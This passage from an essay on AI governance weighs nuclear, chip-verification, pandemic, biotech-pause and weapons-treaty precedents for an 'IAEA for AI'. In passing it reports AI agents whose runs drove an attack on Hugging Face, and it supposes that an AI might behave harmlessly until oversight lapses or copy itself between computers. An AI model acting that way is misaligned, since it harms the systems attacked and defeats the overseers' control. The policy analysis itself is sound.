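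Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators left such a large gap. They expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and thought few countries could build the whole chain of facilities alone. They also doubted that governments would let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked.

After Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program from inspectors, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country that accepts it. But inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look, and many countries have not signed. Reaching conclusions is also slow. In its report for 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

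### How the superpowers inspected each other's missiles

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers accept them voluntarily at some civilian plants. The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are therefore a better precedent for an agreement between the two leading AI powers. Their 1972 arms control agreements relied on satellites to verify compliance, because the Soviets thought inspectors would spy. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, added on-site inspections, and the START treaty of 1991 extended them to long-range missiles.

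Each government told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors then went to count and measure them, with an annual limit on the number of inspections. Teams of about 30 foreign monitors lived outside the gates of a few missile factories. They checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary, but they could not enter the factories.

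Some nuclear inspection methods let inspectors learn one fact while the host kept everything else secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from outside. The treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Under New START, the 2010 successor to START, soldiers opened the nose of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An AI company would want similar protection, because a rival that learned how its systems worked could copy them.

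Few people think either superpower built far more missiles than it had agreed to. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and later left the treaty. Satellites and other intelligence seem to have caught the violation, but that didn't save the treaty.

### From uranium to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares making an AI system with making a nuclear bomb. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use thousands of chips to train a model, much as plants turn uranium ore into fuel or weapons material. The table extends this comparison to inspection methods.

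| Nuclear inspection | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Advanced chips | Chips emit no radiation, and training leaves no mark on them |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work |
| Significant quantity | A limit on the computing used in training | Each level of ability takes less computing every year |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof records of what chips do | Chips have to keep working while inspectors watch |
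| Warhead | Trained model | Anyone who has the files can copy them |

In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a border guard with a radiation detector can find smuggled uranium, not smuggled chips.

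Sastry and colleagues admit that chips differ from uranium, because a chip does the work and uranium is the material being worked on. A chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. When a government diverts uranium, some is missing from the accounts, but a data centre could train a forbidden model and still have all its chips. Counting chips therefore shows a country's capacity, and inspectors would need another method to find out how the chips had been used.

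### Baker's case for checking chips

Baker thinks a mechanism built into the chips could solve this problem. Each chip might keep a log of its activity that would reveal any tampering, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanism was intact. He limits the argument to training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and asks whether the obstacles would be worse than the ones nuclear negotiators overcame.

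He considers the obstacles of secrecy, cost and lack of precedent. Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as the IAEA's, or less. Nuclear inspection began with small systems that governments later strengthened, so AI inspection could also start with limited powers. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be ones that governments have managed before.

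The required preparation is substantial, because it includes developing chip mechanisms that are secure, affordable and able to protect trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors could measure radiation from the start, but the main instrument for AI inspections still has to be perfected. Baker also acknowledges that governments are probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, whose leaders called for an IAEA-like body the following month. His argument is still useful, because it shows that we shouldn't expect governments to refuse inspections merely because they are intrusive.

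### Can inspectors tell what chips are doing?

Researchers have since looked for ways to check existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could detect violations on its own, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

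They think the methods that rely on people could be ready soonest, although these work badly if everyone involved is loyal or good at lying. They expect governments could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies one of these technical methods, using measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip.

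*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the data going in and out of a data centre. It would store only the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. If inspectors later asked about a given day, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic. The device would protect secrets much as the covers over the warheads did, but the design is schematic, and a working version would have to withstand a government trying to fool it.

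*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now, but says that it takes a lot of staff and can't be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that want inspection soon may therefore have to let more foreign inspectors into their data centres.

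Periodic visits would also have to be very frequent. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training uses about 30% of that speed. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs at that level. A monthly inspection might catch such a run once, and a quarterly one could miss it entirely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance as well as visits.

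### A limit that would have to keep falling

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, because physics sets a minimum. Critics have argued for years that the IAEA's figures are too high, but the disputed difference has stayed at a few kilograms. The computing needed to train an AI system to a given level, however, falls every year as researchers find better methods.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 81 times fewer (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) after four years, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At that rate, a treaty that banned training above 10²⁶ operations would soon permit what it was meant to ban.

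Estimates of the rate vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Efficiency therefore rose 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, with a central estimate near 3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 times a year in early 2025. These estimates predate the systems of 2026, which may be improving at a different rate. The next table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column uses the same chip and assumptions as before and ignores improvements in chips.

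| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 10,700 |
| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | About 1,000 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 130 |
| 4 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | About 42 |
| 5.3 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | About 14 |

Sastry and colleagues recognise that better methods and cheaper chips will weaken control over time. They also admit that some dangerous systems may not need much computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth as much computing as GPT-4. A similar system might help someone design a pathogen. They worry that monitoring could expose private information or give whoever controls the chips too much power.

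They have a partial answer. While a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, the most capable systems keep using more computing, so the companies with the largest data centres are likely to reach each new level first. Inspectors who watched only those companies could see a danger before it spread, which would give governments some time to prepare. On this view, controlling chips mostly affects when people get a capability. That is useful, but it falls short of the IAEA's aim of preventing new countries from getting the bomb at all.

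### Finding hidden chips

A falling limit weakens the search for secret sites more than any other part of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide inspection into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think governments could watch known chips, cutting off a data centre's power if necessary, and could track new ones because so few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

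Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A secret site built to do 10²⁶ operations in a year would be just large enough to detect if efficiency did not improve. If efficiency tripled every year, after four years the site would need only about 130 chips, which would fit in a few racks in an ordinary office building.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to identify data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find many more. But at least several hundred thousand chips have no known owner, so they would already be unaccounted for when a treaty began.

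If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, this hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would slowly wear out. But each surviving chip would become more useful as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, the hidden chips would probably gain usefulness faster than they failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. The proposed traffic recorder also doesn't cover undeclared chips. It makes sense to develop methods for known sites first, because inspectors have to start there, but the negotiators who left Iraq's secret programme to the intelligence agencies made much the same choice.

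### What happens after training

Even a complete count of chips would not help much once someone had copied a trained model's files, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious parallel to this in nuclear history. People have copied bomb designs, but they seldom had all they needed because they still lacked the material, whereas a trained model's files already contain the result of the computing. Someone with the files may also be able to remove the model's safety features, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one chip and $200. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished, and any agreement would also need to cover how well companies protect their files. IAEA inspectors have more time after plutonium goes missing, because someone still has to make it into a working bomb.

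### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI. They begin with the familiar point that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb.

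The best reply is that inspectors would not have to watch every use of AI. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and a treaty could cover only the largest groups of them. The IAEA also spends most of its time on civilian plants. This reply addresses how many sites inspectors would have to visit, but it addresses less well what they could learn there. An inspector can measure whether uranium is more enriched than a power station needs, but a permitted AI model and a forbidden one may come from the same chips by nearly the same process.

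Horowitz and Kahn also argue that access to AI's inputs is harder to restrict than access to plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

The contrast between nuclear material and AI chips is weaker than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Plutonium and enriched uranium, like advanced chips, are scarce because they are hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no country could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Nuclear controls have also failed to stop smuggling, which North Korea used to build up its programme. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that chip controls are becoming harder to rely on. Any controls will need China's consent if it develops its own supply of chips, and rising efficiency would weaken them even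 if every chip stayed where it was.

Finally, they object that even a crude nuclear weapon changes how others treat a country, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves.

However, treaties can set a limit where there is no natural threshold. Uranium enrichment is also a matter of degree, and the IAEA's 25 kg figure is a convention that experts dispute. START limited missiles to agreed numbers, although one more missile would have made no difference. A limit on AI would be just as enforceable if inspectors could measure it, but companies would train models up to the limit and argue about where it lay, because a model just under it may be nearly as useful as one just over it. Half the material for a bomb, by contrast, gives a country no bomb. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, though they call the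 idea unproven, and many people who want a treaty are worried about precisely that case.

### What would an "IAEA for AI" do?

Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen existing regulators and standards bodies than spend time on an IAEA for AI. The two approaches overlap, because some of the functions such an agency could have don't depend on controlling chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international agency that would write safety standards, share the benefits of AI, and monitor and inspect data centres.

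Writing standards would be the easiest function to start with, since experts can agree on a test without access to anyone's facilities. But it is hard to know what the test results mean. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm before it happens. A standard could be precise and easy to check without making anyone safer. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a company could prove that it complied with a limit on the operations used in training, but this wouldn't show whether the limit reduced the danger.

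Inspection could begin with the largest data centres. The 2025 proposal is to check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would expose few trade secrets. Countries might accept such checks in return for benefits, as they accepted IAEA inspectors partly to get help with nuclear power. Hatz describes a plan by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which participants would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict what they supplied to countries that stayed out.

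This kind of bargain suits countries that want access to AI and have little of their own. The United States and China already have it, and their companies create the risk that people most want to limit. An IAEA for AI would have to inspect these two countries, whereas the existing IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China might prefer to inspect each other first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and leave the rest of the world to an agency.

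The IAEA is least helpful as a model for enforcement. If a country cheats, the agency can only withdraw its assistance and report the country to the UN Security Council, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties. Early inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Reports of AI violations would go to the same council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

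Each side could still threaten to abandon its own limits if the other cheated, which is how the missile treaties worked. That threat is useful only if inspectors find the violation before the cheater gains a lead the other side can't make up.

Engineers could design chips to stop working unless a licence is regularly renewed, a means of enforcement that uranium does not offer. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could abuse this power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Older chips would not have the feature. The host government would also still control the building and could expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

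## What can pandemics and biotechnology teach?

People who fear losing control of AI often compare it to a pandemic because a virus, unlike a nuclear bomb, spreads without anyone deciding to use it. Biology also offers comparisons with scientists, who have several times held back from research they thought dangerous, and with governments, which have banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty. Because a pandemic is a disaster, a research pause is a decision by scientists or their funders, and a treaty is a bargain between governments, evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

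### Warning and delay in 2020

COVID-19 surprised governments that had received many warnings. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review for the World Health Organization, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had recommended better preparations since the influenza pandemic of 2009. Governments never carried out most of the panels' advice. Specialists also knew that the SARS outbreak of 2003, which killed 774 people, had been a near miss. Doctors contained it because patients did not pass the virus on until several days after they fell ill. A virus that spreads before people have symptoms, as the one that causes COVID-19 does, is much harder to stop.

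WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 30 January it declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Its advisers said that countries could still interrupt the spread, but most governments did little until March. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments delayed because they did not fully appreciate the threat and because, while they were unsure how bad it would be, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting.

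Waiting does a lot of harm when a danger multiplies. If infections double every three and a half days, restrictions that start a week later begin with four times as many infected people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling which suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. This estimate is counterfactual, and it assumes that people would have obeyed the rules as well a week earlier as they did on 23 March. The inquiry also thinks that the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if milder restrictions had begun sooner, which would mean that governments made drastic measures more likely by delaying to avoid them.

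Countries had also measured their readiness badly. The United States ranked first on one index of health security, but neither that index nor the official assessments predicted which countries would cope well. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response thinks these measures gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to act fast, and recommends regular drills. An AI company's written safety policy could be just as poor a guide to what its staff would do in an emergency. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the evaluation continue after they had seen the agents' message board.

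The panel admits that the case for acting early looks stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. It also studied an outbreak that did become a pandemic. In 1976, American officials feared that a new swine flu would be as deadly as the influenza of 1918, and the government vaccinated over 40 million people within months. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 recipients. A government that responded to every alarm as it should have responded to COVID-19 would sometimes cause harm without preventing a pandemic.

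### How AI differs from a virus

COVID-19 grew quickly because each infected person infected others. The analogy holds only if some process in AI also drives its own growth. An AI agent might copy itself from one computer to another, or AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A virus spreads without anyone keeping it running, whereas much of the activity behind the Hugging Face attack stopped when the agents' runs ended.

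Harm from AI can cross borders at least as easily as a virus, since an AI agent with internet access can attack a computer in any country. Governments are legally required to tell WHO about a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of identifying it, but no worldwide duty of this kind exists for AI incidents. Copying the health rules would not be enough, because the panel found that those rules made officials slow to verify information and emphasized what countries should not do more than what they should.

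Pandemics also recur. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so health officials can roughly estimate how often to expect one and what it might cost. In 2016 an international commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation, and put the potential cost of pandemics over the 21st century at more than $6 trillion. A century of that spending, $450 billion, would pay for itself if it prevented about 8% of those losses. Nobody can make this estimate for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Governments neglected pandemics even though they could make it, so I would not be surprised if they neglected AI too.

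The other main difference is that a pathogen does not plan. The virus did change during the pandemic, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry says governments should have foreseen a variant like Alpha, which spread faster and caused a surge in late 2020. But Alpha spread because of a chance mutation. A virus can't read a government's plans or behave harmlessly until a lockdown ends, as a capable AI system might. Unlike a virus, though, an AI system runs on machines whose owner can read its records and cut the power.

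### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. One planned experiment would have put genes from a tumour virus into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut, and some biologists worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, whose own laboratory had planned that experiment, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of work. The following February about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the research could resume under restrictions.

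Riskier experiments had to be done in more tightly sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these restrictions into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

Pausing was fairly easy because most of the people who could do the experiments belonged to one small community. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the field did not yet sell anything. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, quotes Berg's later claim that the pause was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". But Berg had organised the pause, and nobody was inspecting laboratories to check compliance. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus at about the same time as their government was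 setting up a secret organisation to develop weapons using genetic engineering.

No cancer epidemic followed, and NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as experiments showed the risks were smaller than feared. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can stop work and agree on precautions, but not that the precautions prevented a disaster.

A later attempt at restraint in genetics failed. From 2015 scientists called for a halt to changing the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Vermeer notes that more people had a say than in 1974, more money was at stake, and the disputes were about ethics as well as safety. Even without those difficulties,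 one determined scientist could have broken the pause.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly, so that scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, at first for 60 days, and began to resume it about a year later.

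The American government went further in October 2014. After several accidents with dangerous pathogens in its own laboratories, it stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a system for reviewing individual proposals. An executive order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

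The government could stop this work because it was paying for it. The 2014 pause halted 21 projects, although NIH later let ten continue. It set back a few research groups and may have prevented discoveries that some of them thought could have helped with vaccines. The projects it covered seem to have complied, but it did not apply to research funded privately or by other countries. NIH money supported coronavirus experiments in Wuhan during the pause, and NIH officials and their critics have argued ever since about whether those experiments met the definition of the research being paused.

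A pause in government funding would affect advanced AI much less, because private companies pay for most of the leading work. A government that wanted to stop them would have to pass a law or restrict their access to chips.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and crops.

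In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, a warning described in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal, but changed their minds when they analysed the danger. Their decision to give up their own goal is stronger evidence of sincerity than a call for other people to stop would be.

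In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built some of the parts. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected that others were doing so. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September (kz24.news, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years.

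Building a mirror bacterium would take a lot of money and many specialists, so funders and scientists can both help prevent it. Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to pay for mirror organisms. Holding back also gives up little, because the field's useful products are individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs and which companies can develop without making a living cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which by most accounts offer no substantial benefit, with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage.

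The restraint appears to be holding so far. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) says that no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, although Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have named a mirror cell as their goal. This is weak evidence that scientists would hold back if they were able to build one, because none of them can yet.

Scientists also disagree about how large the danger is. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria. He thinks drug-resistant natural pathogens are the greater threat. Researchers can safely test some of his objections by studying how immune cells and antibiotics interact with individual mirror molecules.

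Even people who want a ban on mirror life disagree about where it should begin. Some would allow a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could help to manufacture drugs. Others think it would bring researchers too close to making a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning, argues for stopping well before the last dangerous step, because even slightly crossing a line drawn there could be disastrous. Kalra and colleagues call mirror life a governance challenge "without precedent" because the first successful experiment might also be the first uncontrollable one. Many people make the same argument about superintelligence. In both cases, the argument implies that waiting for clear evidence of harm is a poor plan if the evidence would arrive too late to use.

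### What would restraint cost in AI?

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants related to mirror life, totalling nearly $4 million. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in a single financial year, about 20,000 times as much. An AI company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, whereas the scientists who paused in 1974 had no customers and few investors.

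If a pause applied only to training more capable AI systems, companies could keep selling the ones they had, so the pause need not cost the industry its whole value. They would lose future improvements, though, and much of the investment in AI is a bet on those improvements. The useful is also harder to separate from the dangerous in AI than in mirror biology. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be useful without being able to run a company, but customers will pay a lot for a general agent that can plan and act without supervision, and those abilities also worry people.

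In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Vermeer says that even many of its signatories ignored it. He thinks the main obstacle was that AI researchers, unlike the biologists of 1974, did not agree about the risk, though he acknowledges that an incident that made the danger obvious might change this. The attack on Hugging Face led to proposals for coordination, but not to an industry-wide pause as of early October 2026.

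Even companies that agreed about the danger would fear being overtaken, as Joliot's team did in 1939. Agreement would be easier for AI companies than for biologists in one respect, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems and so fewer people would have to agree. But each of them would have to give up far more than a biologist would.

### A treaty without inspections

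The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, and many officials thought such weapons had little military use, so they saw less need to check for cheating.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Its secret organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts could not settle whether this was true until investigators reached the city after the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons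 programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat who later moved to America, said he had believed the Americans were secretly developing such weapons too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. The lack of inspections therefore made cheating easier and left honest governments unable to prove their honesty.

Vermeer classifies recombinant DNA as having no military use, and treats biological weapons as a separate subject because international law forbids them. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to reject that distinction. The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to prevent accidents, and their precautions could not stop a government that wanted dangerous organisms. An agreement among AI researchers about safe experiments would not stop a government that wanted dangerous AI either.

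### A treaty with inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It divides the chemicals of concern into three lists by how much legitimate use they have, and sets stricter rules for those with almost none. Inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out.

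In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that countries had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors had much less success with undeclared weapons, a weakness that nuclear inspections shared. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after it joined the treaty in 2013, but international investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. The treaty lets a member country demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, but no government used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

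The better record of the chemical treaty doesn't prove that inspections made the difference. Governments negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, when Washington and Moscow had already decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons. A Soviet government willing to hide Biopreparat would probably have refused serious inspections in 1972, or hidden the program from the inspectors too.

Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but a technician can grow a large stock of bacteria from one small vial, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. American and Chinese officials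 could make the same objection to AI inspections.

AI resembles chemistry during training, which takes a large and expensive site, and biology afterwards, when anyone who has the files can copy them.

### What this supports for AI

The experience of COVID-19 suggests that governments should decide in advance what evidence about AI would trigger action and what that action would be. Otherwise they are likely to wait until the danger is certain, when acting may cost more and achieve less. The argument is weaker for AI mainly because nobody has measured how often AI disasters happen. Unlike preparations for a pandemic, which will almost certainly be needed one day, preparations for an AI catastrophe may never be needed. AI systems' ability to plan affects which preparations would work more than it affects whether to prepare.

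We can infer from the research pauses that scientists will sometimes stop promising work before anyone is hurt, especially if few people can do it and they agree on what to stop. But none of those pauses required an industry to give up anything like the income that companies expect from AI, so they are a better precedent for banning a few especially dangerous experiments than for halting progress in general.

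The weapons treaties suggest that a ban on some kinds of AI should come with inspections, and that a large commercial industry can operate under them. But chemical inspectors can test samples for a list of substances. For AI, governments would first have to agree on how to define a forbidden system, and then find a way to test for one.

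## What can aviation, the internet and encryption teach?

People who agree about what AI can do often disagree about policy because they compare it to different technologies. For example, someone thinking of enriched uranium wants governments to guard the most capable models, while someone thinking of the early internet wants companies to publish them. In 2024 Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, because influential people were already proposing to draw on how those technologies were governed. He concluded that the best approach depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, how much it costs to build, and whether it needs physical parts that someone can monitor.

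| How dangerous AI is | What it takes to build | Model Vermeer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Very | Large resources, and physical parts that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology, with an international agency |
| Not very | Not decisive | The internet, with private bodies setting standards |
| Very | Little enough for many people to manage | Genetic engineering, with researchers agreeing on norms through trusted scientific bodies |

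Encryption is a warning about the last case, in which governments may be tempted to impose strict controls that don't work.

These conditions are sensible, but people disagree most about the first one, the danger. A system can also move from the first row to the last as training gets cheaper, so a government that set up a nuclear-style agency would need a plan for that shift.

The advice in the last row is the weakest. The biologists at Asilomar could agree on norms partly because few people were able to do the experiments. If many people can build a dangerous AI system, agreement among researchers is harder to reach and easier for one person to ignore. Vermeer admits that consensus may be impossible on some AI activities.

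### How engineers came to run the internet

The American government paid for the early research behind the internet and then left most decisions to the engineers. They circulated proposed standards in open documents called Requests for Comments, and in 1995 the government handed its main research network over to private companies. Vermeer thinks this arrangement may be the best that governance led by the private sector can achieve. The engineers were independent enough to refuse government requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards, once declined to change them to ease lawful surveillance, partly because it thought the change would harm security.

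The internet's early designers worried about privacy and security, but not about danger to human life. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program, now called the Morris worm, that copied itself onto perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then connected. The government responded by funding a team to coordinate emergency responses. Redesigning the network was much harder, because so many people depended on it. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone can see its effects, and hardest once they are clear.

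The internet survived its early mistakes, and engineers have been repairing them ever since. Anyone who proposes the same approach for AI assumes that its mistakes will also be repairable. Vermeer says that supporters of openness need to explain how it would deal with the serious risks that worry other people, and with rival countries that don't share its norms.

### How flying became safe

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new aircraft, the manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable. Engineers usually take this to mean less than once in a billion hours of flight.

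Certification can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 flights, most of them simulated, because the metal had weakened much faster than the designers expected. Manufacturers everywhere changed how they designed and tested cabins.

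In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the regulator, the FAA, and can criticise it. The board cannot punish anyone, and lawyers cannot use its findings on the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, so people have less reason to hide what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) credits shared databases like the board's with much of the improvement in commercial aviation safety over several decades.

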